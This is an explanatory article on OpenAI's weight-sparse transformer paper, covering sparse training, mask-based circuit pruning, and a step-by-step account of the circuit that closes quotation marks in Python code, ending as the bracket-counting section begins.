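# Circuits for closing quotes, counting brackets and tracking variable types in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

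## The models, the coding tasks and what counts as a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the procedure that turns its input into its output. This has proved hard for language models, which predict the next piece of a text, even when the behaviour is trivial. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), a team of six at OpenAI, tried to make it easier by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of the connections inside them to zero. For each of a set of simple coding tasks, they then cut the model down to the few parts needed to perform it, which they call a circuit. They explained three of these circuits by hand. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper for 2026, with the abstract unchanged.

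### Inside a transformer

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer works on tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list. Gao and colleagues built a list of 2,048 tokens from their own data. This list is tiny by current standards, and how it splits Python code matters for the tasks. For example, an opening parenthesis followed by a double quote, `("`, is a single token, as are `('`, `")` and `')`.

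At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each coordinate of that vector is a residual channel, and most of the models have 2,048 of them. The token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, sets the channels' starting values, which a stack of layers, numbered from 0, then changes. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. A normalization step rescales the whole vector to a standard size before each block reads it, and the block adds its output back to the channels. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the channels into one score per token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token.

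An MLP block is a row of neurons that processes each token position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of residual channels at that position, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function (GELU) that maps negative totals to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The block then multiplies each neuron's output by a second set of weights and adds the results to the residual channels.

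Moving information between tokens is the work of attention heads. From the residual channels at each position a head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, with only 16 coordinates apiece in most of these models. Those coordinates are the query, key and value channels. At position $t$ the head outputs

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r)}\;v_s$$

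(leaving out a constant that scales the dot products), and one more weight matrix adds $o_t$ to the residual channels. The fraction is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to the earlier token $s$. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and values determine what it copies. Two special cases come up again with the circuits. If the query is close to zero, every exponential is close to 1 and the head averages the values of all the tokens so far. Since the shares add up to 1, an ordinary head has to attend to something, even when nothing in the text is relevant. Some of the models avoid this with an attention sink, a learned term in the denominator that belongs to no token. When the sink term is much larger than the other terms, the head's output is close to zero.

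### Why dense weights are hard to read

In an ordinary, dense model, almost all weights are nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every residual channel. The inputs that make a given neuron fire often have no evident theme.

The suspected reason is superposition. There are many more concepts worth representing than neurons or channels, and any one concept is absent from most text. A model can therefore store each concept as a pattern spread over many channels and let the patterns overlap. It loses a little accuracy on the rare occasions when two clashing concepts appear together, but it can represent far more concepts. If this is right, a single weight in a dense model serves many unrelated purposes, and none of them is visible in the weight itself. Gao and colleagues describe superposition as the idea that a dense model approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled,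 sparsely connected network, and they call it "one hypothesized cause" of the difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also treats superposition as a hypothesis, though one of the field's core ones.

Most attempts to deal with superposition start from a trained dense model and learn a new set of coordinates in which its activity looks sparse. Gao and colleagues worry that a circuit drawn in learned coordinates may partly reflect the coordinates, so they change the training instead. When a neuron can connect to only a few channels, spreading a concept across hundreds of channels uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training should favour giving the concept its own channel or neuron. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), contrasts dense networks,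 where each neuron connects to thousands of others, with networks that have many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. It calls the approach a research bet, which seems right because a sparse model might still have superposition, with concepts spread over a few nodes instead of hundreds. Gao and colleagues do find some of this in their harder tasks.

### Training with most weights at zero

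The architecture is close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most of the models have eight layers and handle up to 256 tokens at a time. Training minimizes the usual next-token loss with a standard optimizer, AdamW, but adds a new step. Immediately after each optimizer step, the training code keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, those largest in magnitude, and sets the rest to zero. The rule also covers the biases and token embeddings.

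The optimizer still computes gradients for the zeroed entries, so a weight that drops out at one step can return at a later one if its update is large enough. Training therefore determines which connections survive. All connections are present at the start, and the permitted number of nonzero weights then falls linearly to its target over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to go permanently silent. Gao and colleagues say this minimum worsens the loss and that they might drop it in future.

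The constraint on activations is milder. Wherever a block reads, computes or writes, the model keeps only the quarter of the values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. The residual stream is not limited this way, because it is a sum of many writes.

One component is fully dense by design. It is a table with an entry for every ordered pair of tokens, about 4.2 million numbers, and it adjusts the next-token scores based on the latest token alone. It can't capture patterns that depend on earlier tokens, such as `import` often following `from` plus a name. But much of Python is predictable from the latest token, and the table means the sparse weights don't have to store those patterns. It doesn't help with closing quotes or tracking types, because the two prompts the model has to tell apart end in the same token.

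Gao and colleagues report that a bug made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within a short stretch in the middle of training, instead of following the gradual schedule. They kept the bug because fixing it made the models very slightly worse. They also warn that numbers from different plots are hard to compare, because many experiments used slightly different settings. A larger drawback is that all of the models need far more computation than dense models of the same ability.

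Two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, generated all of the synthetic training text. It consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens meant to be closer to the full range of Python code. The simple part follows TinyStories, a 2023 project in which very small models learned to write coherent English from simplified stories. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple data would lead to clean circuits in small models. They did not test whether it made a difference, so it is unclear how much of the circuits' cleanness comes from sparse weights and how much from simple data. This does not affect comparisons with dense models trained on the same text.

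### Twenty two-way choices

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand so that they had specific behaviors to explain. In each task, the model is given the beginning of a piece of Python code and must choose between two possible continuations. In one, a loop header continues with `in` if the loop is a `for` and with a colon if it is a `while`. In another, the code continues with a colon inside a dictionary and with a comma inside a list. In a third, the model must choose whether to open a file for reading or for writing, based only on the file's name. The prompts come in pairs, one for each answer.

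The three tasks with hand-explained circuits are `single_double_quote`, `bracket_counting` and `set_or_string_fixedvarname`. The pairs below are modelled on the illustrations that Gao and colleagues give.

| Task | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | `print("Circuits` | `")` |
| | `print('Circuits` | `')` |
| Closing a list | `values = [[5, 3` | `]]` |
| | `values = [5, 3` | `]` |
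| Using a variable | `current = set()` … `current` | `.add` |
| | `current = ""` … `current` | `+=` |

In the last pair, the dots stand for several lines of other code, such as a loop over the neighbours of a node in a graph. Python code adds to a set with `.add` and to a string with `+=`, so the right continuation depends on an assignment several lines earlier. The variable is called `current` in every prompt of this task, so the circuit explained by hand only has to handle that name. A related task, `set_or_string`, varies the name from pair to pair, so its circuit has to handle names in general.

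These tasks are easy for a modern coding assistant, and even for a far weaker model. Gao and colleagues use them because a person can say in advance what a correct procedure would look like, and then check whether the model has it. They picked these three from the 20 tasks because their circuits looked simple, so the later evidence does not come from a random sample. They spent roughly a day of one researcher's work on each.

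### Two models behind three circuits

The three circuits come from two models. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, which documents the code and weights that accompany the paper, the quote circuit comes from csp_yolo1, which has 118 million parameters, including zeros. The bracket and variable-type circuits come from csp_yolo2, which has 475 million.

The smaller model is older, and OpenAI trained it by a somewhat different method from the one above, with several levels of sparsity at once. It has no attention sinks, whereas csp_yolo2 does. It must also be deeper than the usual eight layers, since its quote circuit uses an attention head in layer 10. The quote circuit is neater than the other two, but this may be partly because of these differences between the models and not only because of the task.

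OpenAI's model card *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* identifies its ready-to-run model as csp_yolo2. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026), which studies how the same copy responds to different Python constructs, reports that it has 8 layers and a residual stream 2,048 wide.

About 99% of the weights in csp_yolo2 are probably zero, though that figure is approximate. Gao and colleagues give the figure of 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, or 99.9% zeros, only for their sparsest models, and the model card gives no figure. The 99% estimate comes from *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), which tested weights one at a time in a code model from this release, presumably csp_yolo2. In a model with 475 million parameters, 99% zeros leaves about 4.75 million nonzero weights, compared with 475,000 at 99.9%. A rough check against a separate series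 of models, which Gao and colleagues trained to study scaling, also makes 99% more likely. They allowed those models between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and at a total size of 475 million parameters even the lowest allowance is about 1 in 500. Only the largest size, 1.9 billion parameters, gets down to 1 in 1,000.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

What counts as a small circuit depends on what counts as a part. Earlier work on circuits often took whole attention heads as its units, and a diagram with a dozen heads in it can stand for more than a million weights. Gao and colleagues use the finest units that the architecture offers. A node is any one of these:

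- a single neuron, after its GELU curve;
- a single query, key or value channel of an attention head;
- a read of one residual channel by one block;
- a write to one residual channel by one block.

An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit has 3 nodes (a read from one residual channel, one neuron, and a write to one residual channel) and 2 edges (the weight into the neuron and the weight out of it).

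Each read from or write to the residual stream belongs to a particular block, so one residual channel can supply many nodes. If the attention blocks of layers 2 and 3 both write to channel 1249, those writes are two nodes, and a circuit can include just one of them. In an attention head, edges run from residual reads to query, key and value channels, and from value channels to residual writes. Multiplying queries by keys involves no weight, so it adds no edge, even when the circuit relies on it. A query channel and its matching key channel count as two nodes, although neither is much use alone. Gao and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have treated each pair as one unit.

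A circuit is a set of nodes, together with the edges between them, that still performs a task when every other node in the model is frozen at its average activation. Pruning is the search for the smallest such set. It selects only nodes and keeps the edges between them. A circuit includes the same nodes for every prompt in the task and at every token position. This is stricter than explaining one prompt at a time, where a different set of parts could account for each example.

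Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by its number of edges and average across tasks with the geometric mean, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. They treat edge count as a proxy for how well a person could understand the circuit. But a circuit with few edges can still contain a node whose activity no one can interpret, which can only be discovered by examining the circuit directly.

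## How pruning cuts a circuit out of the model

A model of this kind contains far too many possible circuits to test them all. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) describes weight-sparse models trained to predict steps of formal proofs. Their models have eight layers, each with 2,048 residual channels, 128 attention heads of 16 channels and 8,192 neurons, which is close to the shape of most of OpenAI's. Counted as above, each model has about 180,000 nodes, and any subset of them is a candidate circuit. Testing nodes one at a time would be feasible but would miss those that matter only in combination. Gao and colleagues instead keep the model's weights fixed and use gradient descent to learn a set of numbers that determine which nodes are in the circuit.

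### A switch on every node

Each node $i$ gets one trainable number, its mask parameter $\tau_i$, which the code keeps between −1 and 1. A step function turns it into a switch: $m_i=1$ if $\tau_i$ is positive, and $m_i=0$ otherwise. The model then runs with

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

in place of the node's activation $x_i$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. Gao and colleagues describe this replacement in words. The formula comes from Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, who applied the same method to image classifiers.

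A kept node computes as usual. A deleted node outputs its average value at every token of every prompt, so it can't carry information about whether a string began with a single or a double quote. Later layers still receive that constant, which is one reason people argue about mean ablation.

Each node has a single switch for all tokens, so a node that helps at one token and does harm at another stays in the circuit only if it helps enough overall.

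Gao and colleagues put masks on what each block reads, computes and writes, but not on the token embeddings, the final matrix or the dense table of token pairs. These unmasked parts stay active in every circuit and don't count towards its size. The table can't distinguish between the two prompts in a pair, but it can help rule out tokens that never follow the latest one.

### Getting a gradient through a step

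Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss changes when that parameter moves slightly. With a step function, the loss usually doesn't change. If $\tau_i$ goes from 0.40 to 0.41, the node stays on and the loss is the same. The slope is zero everywhere except at $\tau_i=0$, where the function jumps and has no slope, so a standard optimizer would never move any of the switches.

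The way around this is to use one function for running the model and another for learning. When the model runs, the code applies the real step, so the measured loss always belongs to a circuit whose nodes are fully in or fully out. When the code computes gradients, it pretends that the step was a sigmoid, the smooth S-shaped curve $s(\tau_i/T)=1/(1+e^{-\tau_i/T})$, where the temperature $T$ sets how gradual the rise is. Combining the sigmoid's slope with the formula above gives

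$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \tau_i}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{T}\,s(1-s)\sum \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $s$ is short for $s(\tau_i/T)$ and the sum runs over all tokens and prompts in the batch. The two factors inside the sum are the sensitivity of the loss to the node's value and the distance between the node's real activation and its average. Neither of them disappears when the node is off, because the model still computes $x_i$ before the mask discards it. A node that pruning has deleted can therefore come back.

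Keeping $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1 helps prevent switches from getting stuck for lack of a gradient. At $T=1$, the first setting that Gao and colleagues try, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 in the middle of that range and about 0.20 at the ends. The gradient is biased, though, because it belongs to a smooth function that the model never uses. The updates are therefore only roughly right, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

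### The price of a node

The masks minimize

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The first term is the circuit's cross-entropy on the task. The second is the number of nodes that are switched on, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. The search for good settings starts from $\lambda=0.0001$. At that value, a node is worth keeping if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

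The second term pushes every switch down, and only nodes that reduce the task loss are also pushed up. The parameters start near 0.1 with small random variations, so with the initial settings practically every node begins switched on, and pruning removes nodes from there. Each update uses 64 pairs of prompts.

The penalty applies to nodes, but Gao and colleagues report circuit size as the number of edges. Circuits with fewer nodes usually have fewer edges, but the circuit with the fewest nodes need not have the fewest edges. They say that pruning edges directly would be ideal and that they chose nodes because this was computationally simpler. They also tried a smoother mask, based on random gates that can be partly open during training, but couldn't get it to beat the step function.

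### What a task loss of 0.15 means

Gao and colleagues compare the sizes of circuits that reach the same average task loss, which is 0.15 unless they state otherwise. They fix the loss because the penalty $\lambda$ doesn't determine how well the finished circuit performs, and comparing the sizes of two circuits makes little sense if one is much more accurate.

Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. A circuit with a loss of 0.15 on every prompt gives the right answer a probability of $e^{-0.15}\approx 0.86$. But the target is an average over prompts, so a circuit can meet it and still fail on some of them. For example, a circuit would pass if it gave the right answer a probability of 95% on nineteen prompts out of twenty and only 13% on the twentieth. It could get at most about a fifth of the prompts wrong, since each wrong choice has a loss of at least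 $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

The meaning of the loss also depends on which tokens the softmax covers. If it covers only the two candidate answers, a loss of 0.15 means that the right answer is about six times as likely as the wrong one, and guessing would score 0.69. The circuit could then pass even if it put almost all of the model's probability on some third token. If the softmax covers all 2,048 tokens, the right answer also has to be more likely than every other token, which is harder to achieve with most of the model frozen.

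Gao and colleagues write only of "task cross entropy", without specifying whether they computed it over the whole vocabulary or only the two answers. The two-answer version seems more likely, because they call the tasks binary predictions that force the model to choose between two completions, and they describe one task as measuring the probability of one continuation against another. OpenAI's released code doesn't settle the question because it leaves out the pruning algorithm. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, had to write a new implementation to repeat the work on models trained on simple stories, and used the whole vocabulary for one task and only the two answers for the other two. So 0.86 is probably the right answer's share of the two answers' combined probability, though the other tokens may count too.

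The target of 0.15 is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues vary it from about 0.002 to 0.5 in one experiment, and find that they can make circuits as accurate as they like by keeping more edges. Sheng and Fu, who used 0.12 for some of their own circuits, argue that anyone making a claim about a circuit should report its loss budget and selection rule, because many different circuits can preserve the same behaviour. A node missing from one of OpenAI's circuits may well be useful in the full model, but not useful enough to be needed at the 0.15 target.

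### From trained masks to a finished circuit

When training ends, the number of nodes switched on may be quite far from the number needed to reach the target loss of 0.15. Gao and colleagues therefore search for the right number, $k$, by bisection. They test a value of $k$, check whether the loss is above or below the target, and halve the remaining range. With 180,000 candidates, this takes about 18 tests. Presumably they keep the $k$ nodes with the highest mask parameters, though they don't say so explicitly.

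Gao and colleagues found that pruned models were often badly calibrated, meaning that they assigned too much or too little probability to their predictions. To correct this, they next fit a scale and a shift to the final scores, using 16 steps of a standard optimizer (L-BFGS). They acknowledge that it's "unclear whether this is principled to do in general".

The adjustment can lower the loss a lot, at least if the loss is computed over only the two answers. If a circuit always scores the right answer 0.5 higher than the wrong one, the right answer gets a probability of 0.62 and the loss is 0.47, far above the target. Multiplying the scores by four widens the gap to 2, which raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit passes without any change to its nodes.

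The shift can also turn wrong answers into right ones. It has to treat the two answers differently, because adding the same amount to every score has no effect on a softmax. For example, a circuit might favour the double quote by 3 when a double quote is right and by 1 when a single quote is right, so that it always answers with a double quote. Subtracting 2 from the double quote's score makes it answer both kinds of prompt correctly, and doubling the scores then lowers the loss to 0.13. A circuit that passes the target therefore separates the two kinds of prompt, which is most of what an explanation needs, but it may not give the right answers unaided.

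Some circuits may not have gone through this step. OpenAI's documentation for the release lists several batches of pruned circuits, and only one is labeled "logit scaling". Two others come from older, unpublished versions of the algorithm, one of which aimed for a fixed number of nodes instead of a fixed loss. Readers who open a circuit in the public visualizer may want to check which batch it belongs to.

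The last ingredient is a lot of repetition. The result depends heavily on settings such as the price per node, the learning rate and the temperature, and Gao and colleagues found these hard to set correctly. For every combination of model and task, they run CARBS, an automatic tuner that proposes new settings based on how earlier ones performed. It goes through 32 rounds of 8 parallel pruning runs, or 256 in all, which comes to 5,120 runs for one model on all 20 tasks. The early rounds generally give poor results, and the circuits improve dramatically towards the end. (One batch in the release used 768 runs per circuit.)

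The retuning makes the comparison with dense models fairer, since a dense model isn't pruned with settings that suit a sparse one. It also means a reported circuit size is the best result of a long search. A better search might find a smaller circuit, so the reported sizes are upper bounds on the size of the smallest circuit.

### Is all this machinery necessary?

Attribution-based pruning takes much less compute than learning masks. It runs the intact model, uses gradients to estimate how much each node contributes to the task loss, and keeps the nodes with the highest estimates. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods and found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss they tried.

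A likely reason is that attribution gives each node a score while all the others are still present. Suppose two nodes carry the same information about the opening quote. Both get similar scores, so a ranking tends to keep both or drop both. Training the masks can remove one, and the gradient for the other then grows because the task now depends on it. The quantity inside the sum above, sensitivity times distance from the average, is a common form of attribution score, so training the masks amounts to recomputing that score thousands of times as the circuit shrinks.

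*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports the same advantage in one of Google's ordinary dense models, where learned masks found smaller circuits than methods that keep whatever scores above a threshold. Those masks covered learned features instead of neurons and channels, and used a gradual switch-off instead of a hard step.

However, a smaller circuit does not necessarily represent the full model more accurately. An optimizer that can delete any combination of nodes may leave a circuit that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't, and Drori found cases of this.

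### What the researchers did by hand

The steps so far are automatic, and they produced the average circuit sizes that Gao and colleagues report. The algorithm tends to leave behind a few nodes that have a negligible effect on the task loss, and the researchers removed these by hand from the three circuits they explain. In the bracket circuit, they also merged some redundant parts and rescaled what was left to compensate. They then tested their descriptions of individual nodes by activation patching, which means overwriting a node's activation with its value from a different prompt and checking that the output changes as the description predicts. The researcher-day they spent on each circuit included all of this.

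The finished circuits are therefore much simpler than the algorithm's typical output. In the models that Gao and colleagues trained to study scaling, the average circuit has hundreds or thousands of edges, while the finished quote circuit has 9. The clean-up explains only part of that gap, because the models were different and the quote task is among the easiest of the 20.

Researchers who remove nodes by hand could delete the ones that don't fit their explanation. The task loss is a fair safeguard against deleting nodes that are essential to the task, because the circuit would then do worse at it. It's a weaker safeguard against deleting a backup mechanism, which the full model may use on other prompts or alongside the main mechanism.

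The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. From the 20 tasks, Gao and colleagues picked three whose circuits already looked simple. Their success shows that a person can fully describe some circuits in these models, at least after some tidying, but not how often that would work. The other 17 would probably be harder, given the superposition that remains in the circuits for more complex tasks.

The selection weakens the comparison with dense models much less, because that comparison averages over the whole set of tasks and involves no manual clean-up. It also doesn't make the three explanations less likely to be correct. Each one makes specific predictions about what the model will do when someone changes a particular channel or rewrites the prompt, and those predictions can turn out wrong however the researchers chose the circuit.

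## The circuit that closes quotes

In the quote task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The correct completion is `")` after `print("Circuits` and `')` after `print('Circuits`. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the opening token, so the model has to carry one bit, the type of the opening mark, forward to the last token.

Gao and colleagues used strings that open right after a parenthesis because the tokenizer always turns a parenthesis and quote mark together into a separate token. A bare quote mark can end up in many different tokens, depending on the characters around it. With the parenthesis, the prompts differ in only one token, and the model can answer with one token. The task is narrower than "closing strings" suggests, because it leaves out strings that start after an equals sign or inside a list. It also only requires the model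 to choose which mark to use, while other parts of the model have to determine when the string should end.

### Twelve nodes and nine edges

The circuit uses one MLP block, in layer 0, and one attention head, head 82 in layer 10. In the order in which the model uses them, the nodes are:

- the MLP block's reads of residual channels 205 and 207;
- neurons 2790 and 863 in that block;
- the block's writes to channels 460 and 985;
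- the layer 10 attention block's reads of channels 460 and 985;
- one query channel, one key channel and one value channel of head 82;
- the attention block's write to channel 83.

That makes 12 nodes but only five residual channels, because channels 460 and 985 are each counted twice, once as a write and once as a read. The computation also uses the unmasked token embeddings and final matrix, but the count doesn't include them.

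Channels 985 and 460 have different jobs. Channel 985 is the "quote detector", which responds in the same way to both opening tokens. Channel 460 is the "quote type classifier", which goes up on `("` and down on `('`. (Gao and colleagues call both of them neurons at one point, but the neurons are 863 and 2790.)

Six of the nine edges are in the MLP block, where each neuron has one incoming edge and writes to both 985 and 460. The other three edges connect 985 to the key, 460 to the value, and the value to channel 83. Gao and colleagues' diagram of the circuit shows all nine weights: −0.1, −0.2, −0.15, −0.15, −0.23 and 0.18 in the MLP block, and 1.56, −2.5 and 4.0 in the attention head. It also shows a constant of 0.2 that each neuron adds to its input, and a constant query of 6.

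The signs are enough to work out what most of these weights do. A GELU neuron's output hardly ever goes below zero, so a neuron pushes a channel up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative. The classifier has to go up for one mark and down for the other, which takes one weight of each sign. The only positive weight in the block is 0.18, so it must connect the double-quote neuron to channel 460. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found when they examined the two neurons separately, 863 reads channel 207 and fires on double quotes, while 2790 reads channel 205 and fires on single quotes. (Those numbers match the quote circuit, so at least this part of their study must concern csp_yolo1, which makes it less certain that their figure of 99% zeros describes csp_yolo2.)

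All the other MLP weights are negative, including the two input weights, which are presumably −0.1 and −0.2. A neuron with a negative input weight fires strongly only when the channel it reads is negative. The embedding of `("` must therefore be negative in channel 207, and the embedding of `('` must be negative in channel 205.

### One example of each type

The table shows how both prompts pass through the nine edges. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses a made-up output of 2 for the neuron for each prompt's quote mark. It also uses −0.15 for all three negative weights out of the neurons, although one is really −0.23. It leaves out the normalization before layer 10, which multiplies both channels by the same positive number and so can't change a sign.

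| Edge | Weight | `print("Circuits` | `print('Circuits` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 207 to neuron 863 | negative | neuron outputs 2 | close to zero |
| Channel 205 to neuron 2790 | negative | close to zero | neuron outputs 2 |
| Neuron 863 to channel 460 | 0.18 | +0.36 | close to zero |
| Neuron 2790 to channel 460 | −0.15 | close to zero | −0.30 |
| Neuron 863 to channel 985 | −0.15 | −0.30 | close to zero |
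| Neuron 2790 to channel 985 | −0.15 | close to zero | −0.30 |
| Channel 985 to key | −2.5 | key is +0.75 | key is +0.75 |
| Channel 460 to value | 1.56 | value is +0.56 | value is −0.47 |
| Value to channel 83 | 4.0 | up to +2.2 | down to −1.9 |

When a string opens with a double quote, the embedding of the opening token `("` activates neuron 863, which raises channel 460 and lowers channel 985. Both channels keep these activations through layers 1 to 9, where the circuit has no nodes. In layer 10, still at the opening token, head 82 turns the low activation of channel 985 into a positive key and the high activation of channel 460 into a positive value.

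The rest happens at the last token, `Circuits`. Its query is 6, so the opening token `("` scores 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, and every other token scores close to zero. The head therefore puts most of its attention on `("` and copies its positive value. The last weight multiplies this value by 4.0 and adds the result to channel 83, and the final matrix converts a positive channel 83 into a higher score for `")`.

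With a single quote, neuron 2790 fires instead of 863. Like 863, it lowers channel 985, so the key is positive and the head attends to the opening token. But it also lowers channel 460, which makes the value negative. Channel 83 ends up negative at the last token, and the model predicts `')`.

Gao and colleagues write that channel 985 is positive on both marks, but the weights printed in their diagram make it negative on both. The attention weights also imply that it is negative. If it were positive, multiplying by −2.5 would give a negative key, and with a query of 6 the head would avoid quote marks instead of attending to them. Gao and colleagues may have used "positive" loosely to mean "active". The discrepancy doesn't affect the explanation, because a negative value times −2.5 gives a positive key.

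### Why the words in between don't matter

A string can contain any number of tokens before it closes, and the head has to skip them all. It can do this because neither neuron fires on ordinary words. In the circuit, those tokens all have the same value in channel 985, so they have the same key and get the same low score.

The softmax then amplifies the difference. Each unit by which channel 985 drops at the opening token adds 2.5 × 6 = 15 to that token's score. Attention heads also scale their scores down, by a factor of 4 if head 82 has 16 channels like most heads in these models, so each unit would add 3.75. If channel 985 were 2 units lower at the opening token than elsewhere, that token's score would be 7.5 higher than any other token's, and its exponential would be about 1,800 times as large. It would get more than 99% of the attention in a prompt of ten tokens, and about 88% in one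 of 256 tokens, the longest used in the pruning runs.

Attention to other tokens does little harm. Their values are the same whether the string began with a double or a single quote, so they weaken the signal without reversing it.

The head's 15 other query and key channels (again assuming 16 in total) don't interfere either. Pruning freezes them at their averages, so they add the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax's output.

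### Where to look and what to copy

The circuit needs two channels because the key has to be the same for single and double quotes, while the value has to differ. The head uses channel 985 as its key, so it attends to either type of mark. If it used the classifier, channel 460, as its key, a single quote would get a negative score and the head would attend to all the other tokens instead. The head uses 460 as its value so that it copies the type of quote to the last token, and not just the presence of one.

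Each of the two neurons helps both to detect and to classify quotes, but for only one type of quote mark. Adding their signals with the same sign gives the detector, and adding them with opposite signs gives the classifier.

One neuron could be enough to choose between two answers. If only the double-quote neuron existed, channel 83 would go up after `("` and stay at its usual level after `('`, and the shift that pruning can apply to the final scores would make the model predict a single quote when it found no double quote. That circuit would have six edges instead of nine. The second neuron separates the two cases further, which probably helps explain why Gao and colleagues describe the circuit as completing the task "near perfectly" and not just at the target loss.

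The model could also have done without the neurons. Head 82 could read channels 205 and 207 directly, using five edges, with two into the key, two into the value and one out. But training minimizes the loss on all the Python code, not the size of this circuit, and the neurons may be useful in other ways. For example, they respond only weakly when a channel has the wrong sign, which would limit false signals in the detector if other tokens use channels 205 and 207 for something else.

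### Is the query really constant?

In the circuit, the query channel has no incoming edges. Its value is the same at every token, so the head's query for a quote mark doesn't depend on whether the current token is inside a string. This is partly a result of the method, since pruning froze everything else that feeds the query. The circuit still does the task well, so a constant query is good enough for these prompts, though the query may vary in the full model.

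Gao and colleagues tested that separately. They fixed this one query channel at a constant value, left the rest of the model intact, and found that the loss on the pretraining data rose by 0.000026 nats per token. For comparison, a more drastic change, setting an activation to zero (apparently the head's whole output), raised the loss by 0.000147.

The first number is about 18% of the second, so a head with a fixed query keeps roughly 82% of its value to the model. This supports the description "nearly constant", but almost a fifth of the head's usefulness on ordinary code depends on a query that changes from token to token, and the nine edges don't include that part.

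Both numbers look tiny because they are averages over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with quote marks. Suppose the head matters for 1 token in 500. Holding the query fixed would then raise the loss on each of those tokens by 0.013 nats, and removing the head's output would raise it by 0.074.

Even the larger number is surprisingly low. Lowering the probability of the correct token from 100% to 50% adds 0.69 nats of loss. If removing the head had that effect, an average increase of 0.000147 would mean it affected only 1 token in about 4,700, and Python code must close strings more often than that. Other parts of the full model can probably compensate in part when head 82 is removed, although the test wasn't designed to check this.

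### Strings that the task leaves out

Gao and colleagues say they are confident that the model closes strings this way "on our task distribution". They don't report trying the circuit on harder strings than those in the task, so what follows is inference from the nine edges.

Earlier strings with the other type of quote mark should make the circuit less reliable. Suppose a file contains `print('a')` and then `print("b`, with the second string still open. Both opening tokens have the same key, and the query doesn't give the more recent one extra weight, so the head should divide its attention about equally between them. With the numbers from the table, the average of +0.56 and −0.47 is about +0.05, which barely favours the correct double quote. After three closed single-quoted strings and one open double-quoted string, the average is −0.21, so the circuit should predict the wrong mark.

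Real code often mixes quote types, and the full model seems to handle this better than the nine-edge circuit can. On ordinary code, the head writes almost nothing to channel 83 outside strings. The circuit alone can't produce that result, because its query stays the same after a string closes and the head can still attend to the opening token.

Something else must therefore cancel or override old quote marks. Closing tokens could have keys and values that offset those of the opening token. Or the keys could grow through the text, so that the latest mark gets the most attention. Gao and colleagues mention that some key channels in their models grow like this, which favours recent tokens, but they don't say whether this one does. The part of the query that isn't constant could also help.

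The effect of an apostrophe inside the string is harder to predict. In `print("Don't stop`, the right answer is still `")`, but the model's answer depends on how the tokenizer splits `Don't` and whether the token with the apostrophe has a negative value in channel 205. If it does, neuron 2790 fires, the head attends to two marks of opposite types, and the model may close the string with the wrong one. Otherwise, the head skips the apostrophe like ordinary text. This would be easy to test, and a failure in the full model would be good evidence for the circuit, because that mistake would be hard to predict without knowing the mechanism.

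The circuit can't handle triple-quoted strings, which Python opens and closes with three marks in a row. Channel 83 holds only one number. Its sign can represent double or single quotes, but the channel has no separate way to represent one mark or three. A model that closes triple-quoted strings correctly has to use other parts.

The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 are not part of the explanation, but they are still active in the full model and could carry the information that harder strings require. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough to be optimistic that someone could trace the circuit from the weights alone, without any task data.

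## The circuit that counts bracket nesting

In the bracket task, the model has to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat, as in `values = [5, 3`, and with `]]` if it is nested, as in `values = [[5, 3`. The correct answer depends on how many brackets are still open, whereas the quote circuit only had to carry forward the type of one token.

The tokenizer helps make this a clear choice. Nested lists often have several rows, as in `[[1, 2], [5, 3]]`, and each row except the last ends in `],`, which is a single token. Gao and colleagues point out that a lone `]` is therefore unlikely to end a row in the middle of a list. If the tokenizer split `],` in two, `]` would be a reasonable continuation of both prompts.

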